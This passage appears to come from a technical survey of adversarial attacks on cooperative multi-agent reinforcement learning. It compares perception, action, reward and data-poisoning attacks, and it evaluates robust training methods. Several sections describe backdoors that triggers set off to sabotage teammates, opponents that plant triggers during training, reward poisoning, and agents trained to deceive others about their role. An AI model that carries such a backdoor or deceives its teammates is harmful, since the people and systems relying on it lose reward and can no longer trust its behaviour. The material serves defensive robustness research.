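| Task | Method | Clean team | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger | Win rate with trigger |
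|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m (3 agents) | VDN | 19.64 | 19.35 | 2.73 | 0% |
| 3m (3 agents) | MAPPO | 19.68 | 19.30 | 5.92 | 13.2% |
| 2s3z (5 agents) | VDN | 19.72 | 19.39 | 9.98 | 4.3% |
| 2s3z (5 agents) | MAPPO | 19.93 | 19.37 | 11.70 | 16.7% |
| 8m (8 agents) | VDN | 19.55 | 19.23 | 10.05 | 3.1% |
| 8m (8 agents) | MAPPO | 19.81 | 19.36 | 11.24 | 18.4% |

Without the trigger, the backdoor reduced reward by 1.5% to 3.8% across all the tasks and methods tested. A buyer with no clean team for comparison would be unlikely to notice this loss. When the trigger was present, the team's reward was 41% to 89% lower than the clean team's.

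Part of that loss occurs because the backdoored agent leaves the battle, so its team fights with one agent fewer. The agent also lures teammates into bad positions, and they stop concentrating their fire. In a pursuit task, most agents did not recover quickly after the malicious behaviour ended, because they were in the wrong places.

These results don't measure the effect of false perceptions alone, because the attacker also changes the agent's rewards during training and the enemy unit actually makes the moves that trigger the backdoor. Other backdoors use a falsified observation as the trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) tested MARNet, an earlier backdoor for cooperative teams that responds to a particular texture. The texture cut the win rate from 99.1% to 21.9% for a team trained with QMIX, and from 95.1% to 35.7% for one trained with COMA.

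Yu and colleagues also tested a defence that compares the agents' action probabilities with those from clean play. If the probabilities stay unusual for several steps, the defence starts replacing some of the actions with typical ones. With the texture present, this restored the win rates to 96.9% and 94.2%. However, the defence needs a record of normal behaviour, and they leave for future work attackers who deliberately keep their action probabilities close to normal.

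An attacker can plant a backdoor without falsifying observations or rewards. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a developer trains an agent against a downloaded opponent that occasionally plays a trigger sequence. If the agent responds with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent deliberately starts losing, so the agent earns genuine reward for them. With triggers in only 3% of training, the attack later cut victims' returns by more than 80%. The victims had correctly learned how the training opponent behaved, but later opponents used the same trigger and did not let them win.

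## Comparison with attacks that leave perception intact

An attacker can reduce reward without falsifying any agent's perception. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts attacks into four kinds: poisoning the environment, perturbing the perceived state, inserting actions, and training another player to disrupt the victim. To protect a team, a defender needs to know how serious false perceptions are compared with the other three threats.

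### How each attack reduces reward

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Effect on a policy that has stopped learning |
|---|---|---|
| Action attack | The action, on its way to the environment | The environment responds to the wrong action |
| True-state attack | The state itself | Agents see the new state correctly, but may be worse off in it |
| Reward attack | The rewards that agents receive | None |
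| Data poisoning | The records that agents learn from | None |
| Control of another player | That player's behaviour | The victims may respond badly to it |

Reward attacks and data poisoning change a victim's behavior only through learning. If someone tampers with a trained robot's rewards, the robot goes on delivering the same shelves, because its policy takes only the state as input. A policy that also reads its past rewards would be an exception. McMahan and colleagues define the victim's value by the reward it receives, including any false part, so by their measure a reward attack lowers the value of even a fixed policy. An assessor who cares about deliveries should count the true reward instead.

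A fixed action attack amounts to a change in the environment. If the attacker replaces joint action $a$ with $\tilde{a}$ with probability $\alpha(\tilde{a} \mid s, a)$, the agents face the transition rule

$$\tilde{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\tilde{a}} \alpha(\tilde{a} \mid s, a)\, P(s' \mid s, \tilde{a}).$$

A fixed perception attack changes the agents' sensors instead and leaves $P$ alone. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a team under both attacks at once has the same value as an unattacked team in a suitably altered game. (Their printed transition rule uses the action that the agents chose, where it needs the one that the environment received.)

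### An action attacker can imitate a perception attacker

Take a fixed joint policy $\pi$ and a perception adversary $\chi$. In true state $s$, the agents end up taking joint action $a$ with probability

$$\mu_\chi(a \mid s) = \sum_{\hat{s}} \chi(\hat{s} \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid \hat{s}).$$

Now suppose another attacker can replace the same victims' actions with any others but can't falsify perceptions. It can work out what the victims would have done under $\chi$ and substitute those actions. In each true state, the joint action then has the same distribution, $\mu_\chi$, as it does under $\chi$. Rewards and transitions depend only on the true state and the joint action, so the value is also the same.

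This works for every $\chi$, including the worst one, so the action attacker can always do at least as much harm:

$$\min_{\alpha} V_{\pi,\alpha}(s) \;\le\; \min_{\chi} V_{\pi,\chi}(s) \;\le\; V_\pi(s).$$

The second inequality holds because the perception adversary can always show the truth.

The argument holds only if the action attacker knows the true state and the victims' policies and can replace any action with any other. If the attacker can only change actions slightly, for example by adding at most 5% to a motor's speed, a false perception that makes the robot reverse may do more harm.

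The policies must also depend only on the current perceived state, or the action attacker must be able to strike at every later step as well. Suppose a robot reads its destination once, at the start of a trip, and remembers it. If each attacker can strike only once, the perception attacker does more harm, because a false reading sends the robot to the wrong bay, whereas a replaced action puts it one square off its route, an error it corrects on the next step.

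An unrestricted action attack on every agent is also a poor test of a policy. The attacker chooses every action, so the worst-case value is the lowest return the game allows, whatever the policy. In a perception attack, the attacker changes only what the policy observes and the policy still chooses the actions, so the worst-case value can differ between policies.

### Why the converse fails

A perception attacker can't always imitate an action attacker, because it can only make a victim take actions that the victim's policy would take in some state. In the two-state game of Han and colleagues, if agent 1 always plays $a_1$ and agent 2 responds to the state, the team still earns all 100 points when the attacker deceives agent 1, because agent 1 never uses its perception.

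Replacing agent 1's action with $a_2$ at every step reduces the value to 0 from either state. In state 1 the agents should match, but agent 1 now plays $a_2$ and agent 2 plays $a_1$, so they earn nothing and stay in state 1, where this repeats. If they start in state 2, where they should differ, both play $a_2$, earn nothing and move to state 1.

| Attack at every step | On agent 1 only | On agent 2 only | On both agents |
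|---|---|---|---|
| Show the wrong state | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch the action | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The team loses nothing in the bottom-right entry because switching both agents' actions doesn't change whether they match. A sensible attacker who controlled both agents would switch only one. An attack that changes twice as many actions can therefore do no harm, so the number of changed actions is a poor measure of an action attack's strength.

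Changing the true state does no harm here either. If an attacker moves the team from state 1 to state 2 before the agents look, they see state 2, play correctly and earn their point.

In other games the two attackers are equally strong. On the ring of three locations, the victim makes a different move at each location, so a perception attacker can induce any of the three moves. With the 2025 reward table, an unlimited action attack over five steps would therefore leave the same 16% of the reward as an unlimited perception attack. In general, the two are equally strong if, in every true state and for each action a victim could take, the attacker can show that victim an admissible state that makes it certain to take that action. Small admissible sets usually rule this out, and so do policies that never use some of the available actions.

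### The grid with lava

McMahan and colleagues used the meta-MDP to calculate the best attack of each kind against a single agent. The agent starts in one corner of a 10 × 10 grid and has 20 steps to reach the opposite corner. It earns 1 point for entering the goal and another for each step it stays there, and it loses 20 points whenever it enters a lava cell. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible return is 3. The attacker can act only in two unguarded regions, at the top right and bottom left, and the agent's normal route passes through the top-right one.

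| Attack | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| True-state attack | 0 | 3 |
| Perceived-state attack | −100 | 103 |
| Action attack | −160 | 163 |

The agent never reaches the goal under any of the attacks, so the negative returns correspond to five and eight entries into lava.

The perceived-state attacker gets the agent to walk into lava by making it believe it is somewhere else, while the action attacker chooses the agent's move directly. The action attacker does better, as the inequality requires, probably because the agent's policy doesn't contain every move that the perceived-state attacker would like to use at the right moment.

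After a true-state attack moves the agent, the agent sees where it really is, which limits the harm from what looks like the most powerful of the three attacks. McMahan and colleagues explain that an agent moved into lava leaves at once, so it suffers less. The attacker can still delay the agent, which has only two steps to spare.

This last result seems to depend on a detail of the reward. If the agent had lost 20 points each time the attacker dropped it into lava, an optimal attacker would have done so repeatedly. Since the return is exactly 0, the penalty presumably applies only when the agent enters lava by its own action. If the reward also penalized every step the agent spent in lava, the true-state attack could have been very damaging.

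Neither true-state attacks nor perception attacks are always more harmful. On the grid, the agent could recover after an attack moved it, but not after an attack misled it about its state. If someone carries a robot into a locked room, however, no policy can get it out, and it loses all its later reward even if it never relied on its perception.

### Experiments on the same trained teams

Published experiments can appear to contradict the inequality. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (November 2025) compares its observation attack with several others, including one that directly controls an agent's actions. In the two particle tasks, the observation attack left the team with rewards of −1059.49 and −38.80. The direct-control attack did less harm, leaving rewards of at least −1018.49 and −36.82.

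The inequality compares the best attacks on the same victims, whereas the two attackers in the experiment had different victims and different aims. The observation attacker could pick a new victim at every step and trained on the team's reward. The other attacker always controlled the same agent and chose its actions using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The experiment shows that a good choice of victim can be worth more than full control of one agent.

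*SAJA* (October 2025) has a more controlled design. In its predator-prey tasks, three agents chase one prey or six agents chase two. It tests the same trained teams under attacks on their observations, their actions, and both. All three attacks use the same gradient search, and each has a random control that changes every number by the full permitted amount. The attack on both observations and actions did the most harm.

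But that ranking is close to guaranteed, because an attacker with both options can always leave one unused. Its best attack therefore can't be weaker than the best attack of either kind alone. The more interesting claim is that the joint attack can match the harm of a single attack with smaller budgets. However, an observation here has 16 or 30 numbers, an action has two, and each kind of change has its own limit. Whether small changes to both add up to less than a larger change to one depends on how the reader combines them.

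*SAJA* may also underestimate the harm observation attacks can do. Its search minimises $Q(s + \delta_s, \mu(s + \delta_s))$, where $\delta_s$ is the change to the state and $\mu$ is the agents' policy. The critic therefore evaluates the actions as if the agents were in the false state. The search may settle on a false state that would be bad for the agents if it were real, even when the actions it causes are harmless in the true state. Passing the true state to the critic, as in $Q(s, \mu(s+\delta_s))$, would avoid this. The paper adds a term that rewards large changes in the agents' actions, which may reduce the problem.

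The largest comparison is *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also from October 2025. It subjects the same trained teams to six observation attacks, six action attacks and one change to the environment, in 82,620 experiments. Of the three training methods, MADDPG withstood action attacks best, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better against observation attacks. The paper's explanation is that MADDPG adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, so its agents learn to cope with disrupted actions.

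The study concludes that robustness to one kind of attack doesn't carry over to the other. Its statistical test shows only that robustness to one attack predicts robustness to another less well when the attacks are of different kinds, and the test seems to count every pair twice. The study's comparison of attacks on one agent and on all agents has the same weaknesses. Still, the advice to test a team separately against false observations, even after it has passed a test against action attacks, is reasonable.

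None of this shows which kind of attack costs more. The study uses $\epsilon = 0.1$ for attacks on all agents in both cases, but the symbol has two meanings. For observations, it limits the size of the error. For actions, it is the weight of the attacker's policy in the mixture

$$\epsilon \hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi,$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the attacker's policy. Over 100 steps, the observation attacker can falsify all 100 of an agent's observations slightly, while the action attacker takes over about 10 of its decisions completely.

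### Actions and rewards during learning

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) considers an attacker who wants agents that are still learning to adopt a target policy. The attacker can replace their actions, falsify their rewards, or both, but the agents always see the true state. Liu and Lai call an attack efficient and successful if both its cost and the number of times agents deviate from the target policy grow more slowly than the number of steps. The attacker then interferes at a shrinking share of steps, and the agents eventually follow the target policy almost all the time.

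Replacing actions is not always enough. In one of their examples, two agents each cooperate or defect, once per episode:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 1 each | 0.5 each |
| Agent 1 defects | 0.5 each | 0.1 each |

Suppose the attacker wants both agents to defect, which would cut each agent's reward by 90%, to 0.1. When an agent cooperates, the attacker can redirect the pair to another cell of the table, but no cell gives a reward below 0.1, so cooperating can never look worse than the target. The attacker would instead have to make defection look better by replacing the agents' actions even when they defect, and it would have to keep doing this indefinitely.

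Falsifying rewards can also fail if the false rewards must stay in the normal range from 0 to 1. In Liu and Lai's second example, the attacker wants both agents to defect in each of two steps. If both defect in the first step, they receive 0.2 each and have a 90% chance of reaching a state where defecting again yields only 0.1. If either cooperates, they have a 90% chance of reaching a state where both defecting yields 0.9. Agents that both defect in the first step therefore expect $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ from defecting in the second, compared with 0.82 if one of them cooperates first. The attacker has to offset this difference of 0.64 in the first step, but even if it cuts the reward for cooperating to 0, defecting gains an advantage of only 0.2.

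The mixed attack solves both problems with one rule. Whenever an agent disobeys, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and sets its reward to 0. Disobeying then has no effect on what happens next and never pays. If $\mathcal{R}(T)$ is an upper limit on each agent's regret over $T$ steps (the reward it missed by not using the best single policy in hindsight), the expected cost of the attack is at most

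$$\frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}},$$

where $m$ is the number of agents and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest average reward that the target policy pays any agent in any state. Good learning algorithms have regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so the cost does too. The better the agents are at learning, the cheaper they are to mislead. The attacker needs no knowledge of the game or of the learning algorithm, only a target policy whose rewards are all positive.

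Liu and Lai simulated the two-step game for 10 million episodes. When the target was to defect in every state, the cost of the mixed attack grew more slowly than the number of steps, while the costs of the action-only and reward-only attacks grew in proportion to it. When the target was to cooperate in the first two states and defect only in the third, all three attacks were efficient. Agents who learn to defect everywhere each earn $0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38$ per episode, 81% less than the 2 they would earn by always cooperating.

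The permutation attack described in the previous section must falsify the agents' perceptions at every step of training. The mixed attack needs far fewer interventions in the long run, but it requires control of both the agents' actions and their rewards.

An attacker can also shape a victim's learning by controlling another player. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), the attacker changes the behaviour of the victim's partner during training, as little as possible, so that the victim's best response is a target policy. The victim sees the true state, receives true rewards and learns to respond correctly to the partner it has. This attack can't always succeed, whereas an attacker who can set the victim's rewards to any value always can. For example, the partner can't change what the victim learns if the victim's rewards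 and movements don't depend on it. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given target is achievable is NP-hard.

### False beliefs about the game

A perception attack makes the victim wrong about the current state. Other attacks can leave its perception of the state intact but mislead it about the rewards for its actions, the other agents' goals, or whose side those agents are on. Checking the victim's sensors won't reveal these errors.

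*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who learn a zero-sum game from a fixed set of records. The attacker alters the recorded rewards so that a pair of policies of its choice becomes the only Nash equilibrium in the data. It uses a linear program to keep the sum of the changes small.

A small example shows how this works. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and the table gives player 1's reward, which is also player 2's loss:

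| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 2 |

Up is always better for player 1, and left is always better for player 2, so player 1 earns 1. Suppose the attacker wants player 1 to go down. If the data contain 10 records of (down, left), the attacker can raise the reward in each from 0 to 1.01, a total change of 10.1. Down now looks better than up when player 2 goes left, and player 2 still prefers left, so (down, left) becomes the only equilibrium. When the two play the real game, player 1 earns 0. The total change needed depends on how often each pair of actions appears in the records. With 1,000 records of (down, left), it would be 1,010.

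The game is zero-sum, so the players' total reward stays the same and the loss shows up only in player 1's own reward.

**Preferences.** McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, consider an attacker who is one of the players and spreads false information about its own rewards. They argue that this is often easier than falsifying the victim's rewards, since people usually know what they want themselves but not what others want. In their example, the victim chooses up or down and the attacker chooses left or right. The first number in each cell is the victim's reward:

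| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

A victim who knows these rewards expects the attacker to go left, and goes down. The victim earns 1 and the attacker earns 0. If the attacker convinces the victim that the attacker prefers right, the victim goes up, expecting to earn 1. The attacker then goes left and earns 5, and the victim earns 0.

The victim has lost all its reward, yet the total has risen from 1 to 5.

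A player can also mislead others through its own moves. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a game in which four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to kill the general, and one green soldier cuts wood. Blue soldiers correctly see what is near them, but they cannot see which team the others belong to.

Aitchison and colleagues trained some red soldiers with a bonus for deception, a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation. For each move, red estimates the factor $\rho$ by which the move would multiply an observer's belief in red's true role, and receives a bonus of $-\log \rho$. The bonus is positive for moves that a green or blue soldier would be more likely to make, and negative for moves that reveal red's role.

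Against deceptive red soldiers, blue gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 against ordinary ones. Blue could have scored 0.659 by ignoring the moves and counting how many soldiers each team has. The 95% margins are about 0.08 and 0.07, so the evidence that blue became more confused is fairly weak, and the evidence that it did worse than counting is weaker still.

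Deception raised red's average score slightly, from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10. Blue learned more slowly against deceptive opponents but ended up with about the same result. The false observations in the StarCraft and particle experiments reduced their victims' rewards far more. The games are too different for a direct comparison, but a player who can deceive only through legal moves has a much harder job than one who can alter what others see.

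### What makes a comparison fair

An assessor comparing a perception attack with another kind should use the same victims, victim policies, starting states, game length and method of adding up rewards wherever possible. The attackers should also have the same aim and knowledge. A difference in knowledge is easy to overlook when a method combines two attacks. In the model of Lee and colleagues, the part that falsifies observations uses the agents' observations, while the part that replaces actions also uses the true state and the agents' intended actions. Each attack also needs its own random control, as in *SAJA*, because random actions and random observations can do very different amounts of harm.

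Attack budgets are the hardest part of the comparison. Perturbation size has the units of the observation, such as metres or brightness. Lee and colleagues count how many numbers in an observation the attacker sets to zero. Action attacks usually limit the number of actions replaced or the probability of replacing one. Liu and Lai add the number of changed actions to the total size of the reward changes, which arbitrarily treats replacing one action as equal to moving one reward from 0 to 1.

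No general formula can convert an error size into a number of changed actions, because the conversion depends on the policy. Suppose two policies earn the same return, but one strongly favors its chosen action in every state, while the other often has actions that are nearly tied. An error of 0.1 might change none of the first policy's actions and half of the second's. The effect of the same size of error can also vary from state to state under a single policy.

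One solution is to count what the perception attack actually does. For deterministic policies that depend only on the current perceived state, the expected number of changed actions is

$$N(\chi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big(\pi^i(\hat{s}^i_t) \neq \pi^i(s_t)\big)\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the false state changed agent $i$'s action and 0 if it didn't. The assessor can then allow an action attacker $N(\chi)$ changes on average. It is still at least as strong, since it can make exactly the same changes. Any extra harm comes from using actions that the perception attacker couldn't induce, or from choosing better moments. This comparison measures how much the policy restrains a perception attacker, but it ignores how hard each attack is to carry out.

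The other solution is to set a price for each kind of access. Suppose that an intruder can afford either 40 false observations or 10 replaced actions, perhaps because the robots' cameras are easier to reach than their motors. In the two-state game, showing agent 2 the wrong state for the first 40 steps costs the team

$$1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{39} \approx 33.1$$

points. Replacing its action for the first 10 steps costs 9.6. At these prices the perception attack does more than three times as much harm, although a false observation never does more harm than a replaced action at any single step. If both cost the same, the advantage disappears.

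A ranking of attacks should therefore state the resources an attacker needs for each one. Researchers who can't estimate these can still report the loss from each attack over a range of its own budget, so that readers can compare the attacks using estimates for their own systems.

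## Training agents to lose less reward

Most of the victims so far learned only from true perceptions. Training can also prepare agents for false ones, but its goal is harder to define. Without an attack, a team with a shared reward has a joint policy that is best from every starting state, and training can aim for that policy. Under a perception attack, such a policy may not exist.

### Why no policy need be best from every state

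In the two-state game of Han and colleagues, the agents should match in state 1 and differ in state 2, and a point leads to state 2 and a failure to state 1. The rule that earns 100 without an attack has a worst-case value of 0. Three other policies ignore what the agents perceive, so no false state can hurt them:

| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always different: agent 1 plays $a_1$, agent 2 plays $a_2$ | 0 | 100 |
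| Always the same: both play $a_1$ | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Random: each agent tosses a fair coin | 50 | 50 |

A team that always differs earns a point at every step in state 2 but never leaves state 1. A team that always matches alternates between the states and earns a point at every other step. Its value is $1/(1-0.99^2) = 50.25$ if the first step earns a point and 0.99 times that if it doesn't.

No policy is best from both states. Such a policy would need a worst-case value of 100 from state 2 and at least 50.25 from state 1. To guarantee 100 from state 2, the agents must choose different actions there whatever the adversary shows them. But the adversary can show them the same things in state 1, so they would choose different actions there too and earn nothing.

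The conflict has an exact size. Suppose the adversary shows both agents state 1 all the time. They then match with some fixed probability $p$, whatever the true state, and the values satisfy

$$V(1) = p\,[1 + 0.99V(2)] + (1-p)\,0.99V(1),$$
$$V(2) = (1-p)\,[1 + 0.99V(2)] + p\,0.99V(1).$$

Adding the two equations gives $V(1) + V(2) = 1 + 0.99\,[V(1) + V(2)]$, so the values add up to 100 for every $p$. The worst adversary does at least this much harm from each state, so any policy's two worst-case values add up to at most 100. All three policies in the table reach this limit, so a policy that does better than one of them from one state must do worse from the other.

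Han and colleagues sort the game's 16 deterministic policies by whether the agents match in each state, and conclude that the adversary has no power over a team that matches in both. This is true only if neither agent uses its perception. Suppose both agents play $a_1$ when they perceive state 1 and $a_2$ when they perceive state 2. Without an attack, they always match, but an adversary can show them different states when they need to match and the same state when they need to differ, so their worst-case value is 0. Only the 4 policies in which both agents ignore their perceptions have a worst-case value above 0 from any state. The mistake doesn't affect the proof that no policy is best from both states.

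### Averaging over starting states

Han and colleagues avoid the conflict by weighting each state by the probability that the game starts there. A "robust agent policy" in their sense maximises the average worst-case value:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{s_0} \Pr(s_0)\, \bar{V}_\pi(s_0) = \max_\pi \min_\chi \sum_{s_0} \Pr(s_0)\, V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0).$$

The two sides are equal because, for a fixed joint policy, the same adversary is the worst from every starting state. Knowing the starting state in advance therefore doesn't help the adversary.

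Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The expected discounted reward at step $t$ changes continuously with the probabilities in $\pi$ and $\chi$, and is at most $\gamma^t R_{\max}$ in size. The sum over all steps is therefore continuous, and so is its minimum over $\chi$. Because the set of possible joint policies is closed and bounded, this continuous minimum reaches its largest value at some joint policy.

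In the two-state game, the best policy depends on where the game usually starts. The team should always differ if the game starts in state 2 more than half the time, and always match if it starts in state 1 more than half the time. If the game starts in state 2 in 80% of games, always differing guarantees an average of 80 points, compared with 49.85 for always matching and 50 for acting at random. When both states are equally likely, all three policies guarantee 50. A team can lose a lot of reward if its designer gets the starting probabilities wrong, because always differing earns nothing when the game starts in state 1.

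The aim also takes an attack for granted. With equally likely starting states, a robust policy is worth 50 whether or not anybody attacks, while the ordinary rule is worth 100 if nobody does. Policies in between are possible. Suppose agent 1 always plays $a_1$ and agent 2 follows the ordinary rule with probability $c$, where $c$ is at least one half, and otherwise does the opposite. The team is then worth $100c$ without an attack and $100(1-c)$ in the worst case. If $w$ is the probability that the worst attack takes place, its expected value is

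$$100\,[(1-w)c + w(1-c)].$$

This increases with $c$ when $w$ is below one half and decreases when $w$ is above it. Among these policies, giving up perception helps only if an attack is more likely than not.

### Equilibrium as an alternative aim

He and colleagues aim for an equilibrium instead. In their "robust equilibrium", no agent can raise its own value by changing its policy alone, and no adversary can lower its victim's value by changing its policy alone. For every agent $i$ and every state $s$,

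$$V^i_{(\pi^i,\,\pi_*^{-i}),\,\chi_*}(s) \;\le\; V^i_{\pi_*,\,\chi_*}(s) \;\le\; V^i_{\pi_*,\,(\chi^i,\,\chi_*^{-i})}(s),$$

where the asterisk marks the equilibrium policies and $-i$ stands for everyone except agent $i$ or its adversary. They state that an equilibrium exists under five conditions:

- the rewards are bounded;
- the numbers of states and actions are finite;
- the reward and transition rules don't change over time;
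- different adversary actions produce different perceived states in any given true state;
- all agents share one reward.

They prefer equilibrium to maximising the worst case mainly because it can describe agents with separate rewards. They add that earlier work on robust multi-agent learning with separate rewards used only equilibria, and that the two aims agree in finite two-player zero-sum games. The fifth condition weakens the main argument, since the existence result covers only agents with a shared reward. Han and colleagues reply that an equilibrium for all states need not exist even then. (The six authors who propose the equilibrium are also among the seven who reject it.)

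Their counterexample changes one transition in the two-state game. In state 1, matching earns a point and keeps the team there, but failing to match now moves the team to state 2. They argue that equilibrium requires the agents always to match in state 1 and always to differ in state 2. Agents can't do both if they can't tell the states apart.

This argument leaves out an equilibrium in which both agents toss coins to choose their actions. If one agent changes its policy alone, the pair still matches half the time, so neither agent can gain. The adversaries can't change the result either, so all the inequalities hold. The team's value is 50 from both states.

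The conclusion is right if the two agents can change their policies together, or if one agent makes both choices. Always matching guarantees 100 from state 1, and always differing guarantees 100 from state 2. At an equilibrium neither change can improve the value, so it must already be 100 from both states. The choices must then match in state 1 and differ in state 2, which requires perceiving the two states differently. The adversary could swap those perceptions and reduce the value to 0, so this is not an equilibrium either.

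The one-agent version of this game meets all five conditions that He and colleagues list, so the conditions can't be sufficient. Their proof seems to fail because it solves a separate game for each true state and then combines the solutions into one policy. Two solutions may require different actions for the same perceived state, and an agent that doesn't know the true state can't follow both.

The modified game also shows that an equilibrium can be a poor aim even when one exists. If the agents always match, their expected reward is 100 from state 1 and 99 from state 2, because a single failure moves them to state 1 for good. Attacks cannot change these values. However, always matching is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain one point from state 2 by switching its action. The coin-tossing equilibrium has a value of only 50. Maximising the average worst-case value is therefore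 the better aim for a team with a shared reward. The choice is harder when agents have separate rewards, because the worst case may not be well defined and no theorem in either paper guarantees an equilibrium.

### Training agents and adversaries against each other

For tasks too large to solve exactly, Han and colleagues approximate the maximin problem with RMA3C (Robust Multi-Agent Adversarial Actor-Critic), the joint training method that produced the adversary in their particle experiments. The agents act on the false states, with some random exploration, and the algorithm stores the true states, actions and rewards. At each step it updates the shared critic from a sample of these records, then adjusts the agents to raise the expected reward and the adversaries to lower it. The learning rate is 0.01 for the agents and 0.001 for the adversaries. After training, the agents can act without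 the critic or the adversaries.

The table compares RMA3C with the best-scoring baseline in each column, which may be a different method each time:

| Task | Best baseline, no attack | RMA3C, random noise | RMA3C, trained adversary | Best baseline, trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −381.70 | −390.20 | −400.82 | −515.85 |
| Exchange target | −37.62 | −46.23 | −50.23 | −70.68 |
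| Keep-away | −8.54 | −9.02 | −9.64 | −13.51 |
| Physical deception | 3.03 | 2.48 | 1.23 | −0.70 |

RMA3C scored highest under the trained adversary in all four tasks, although it had trained with that adversary. The margin shrank as the team grew. In cooperative navigation with three agents, RMA3C scored 22% better than the best baseline. With six agents, it scored −3,079.37 compared with MAPPO's −3,121.90, a difference of 1.4%.

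Han and colleagues don't report RMA3C's score without an attack, but its scores under noise give a lower bound if noise doesn't help the team. Without noise, RMA3C would then score at least −390.20 in cooperative navigation, at most 8.50 points below the best baseline. In exchange target, it would be at most 8.61 points below, which is a much larger share of the score.

He and colleagues developed two methods for finding their equilibrium. RMAQ (robust multi-agent Q-learning) keeps a table of values $q^i(s,a,b)$ for each agent, true state, joint action and combination of adversary actions. After each step it finds an equilibrium $(\pi_*, \chi_*)$ of the game that the current table defines in the next state, and updates

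$$q^i(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,q^i(s,a,b) + \alpha\Big[r^i + \gamma \sum_{a',b'} \pi_*(a' \mid \hat{s}')\,\chi_*(b' \mid s')\, q^i(s',a',b')\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

They tested RMAQ on a variant of the two-state game in which the team moves to the other state when it earns a point and stays put when it fails. After about 7,000 steps the team's value settled at 49.99, against an equilibrium value of 50. The equilibrium is again to toss coins, so RMAQ had learned to ignore the state, which halves the team's reward when nobody attacks.

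In the tests that followed, the random team's reward stayed level while ordinary policies' reward fell. But He and colleagues used "strong" adversaries, defined as those that falsify the state more than half the time. In this game too, an ordinary policy whose second agent sees the wrong state with probability $e$ is worth $100(1-e)$, so it beats the random team whenever $e$ is below one half, a range the tests did not cover.

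RMAQ also needs too much memory for larger problems. With five agents, five actions per agent and five per adversary, it stores about 49 million numbers for every true state.

The neural-network version, RMAAC (robust multi-agent actor-critic), replaces the table with critics. Each agent has its own critic, which also takes the adversaries' actions into account, so agents can have separate rewards. The agent adjusts its policy parameters $\theta^i$ in the direction

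$$\mathbb{E}\big[q^i(s,a,b)\,\nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i \mid \hat{s}^i)\big],$$

which makes an action more likely in a perceived state if it led to a high value in the true one. The adversary moves its own parameters the opposite way, to lower the value.

He and colleagues compared RMAAC with MADDPG and M3DDPG in five particle tasks under two kinds of attack. One adds the adversary's chosen error directly, and the other draws the error from a bell curve centred on the adversary's choice. Against its own adversaries, RMAAC scored highest in every task under both attacks, except in keep-away under the direct attack. Without an attack, it beat both baselines only in predator-prey. In an enlarged predator-prey task, it came first with and without an attack.

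The stated limit of 0.5 on the errors is misleading for the bell-curve attack because it limits only the centre of the curve. The curve's standard deviation is 1, so even with the centre at zero, 62% of the errors would be larger than 0.5.

RMAAC policies that also used the previous three observations scored a little higher than memoryless ones in all five tasks. The average rose from 5.71 to 7.72 in physical deception, but only from −210.41 to −208.19 in cooperative navigation.

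The kind of information agents remember matters more than how far back their memory goes. Han and colleagues argue that past observations and actions may not help in their two-state game, for example if the adversary shows random states. Past rewards would help, because scoring a point always leads to state 2 and failing to score always leads to state 1. Agents who can see their rewards know the true state from the second step on, so they can ignore the adversary and secure at least 99 points from either state. A perception attack does not tamper with the rewards, so this defence works wherever agents receive their rewards during use and can identify the state from them.

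### Penalising changes of action

False states reduce the agents' reward only by changing their actions, so several methods add a penalty to the usual training loss when a small error in the observation changes an action. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced such a penalty for single agents, based on their bound on lost value.

Zhou and Liu's *RoMFAC* adapts the idea to large teams. It builds on mean-field learning, in which each agent responds to the average action of its neighbours rather than to each neighbour separately. It trains agents to earn a high reward on true states and penalises them for acting differently when those states are falsified. Guo and colleagues applied four single-agent techniques to QMIX, which combines the agents' separate action values into one value for the team. The techniques include a similar penalty and training against learned adversaries. Guo and colleagues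 also tested the teams against attacks absent from training, a harder test than RMA3C and RMAAC faced.

Like attacks that maximise the change in action, the penalty does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so it discourages both. Too large a penalty would stop agents from reacting to small differences that matter.

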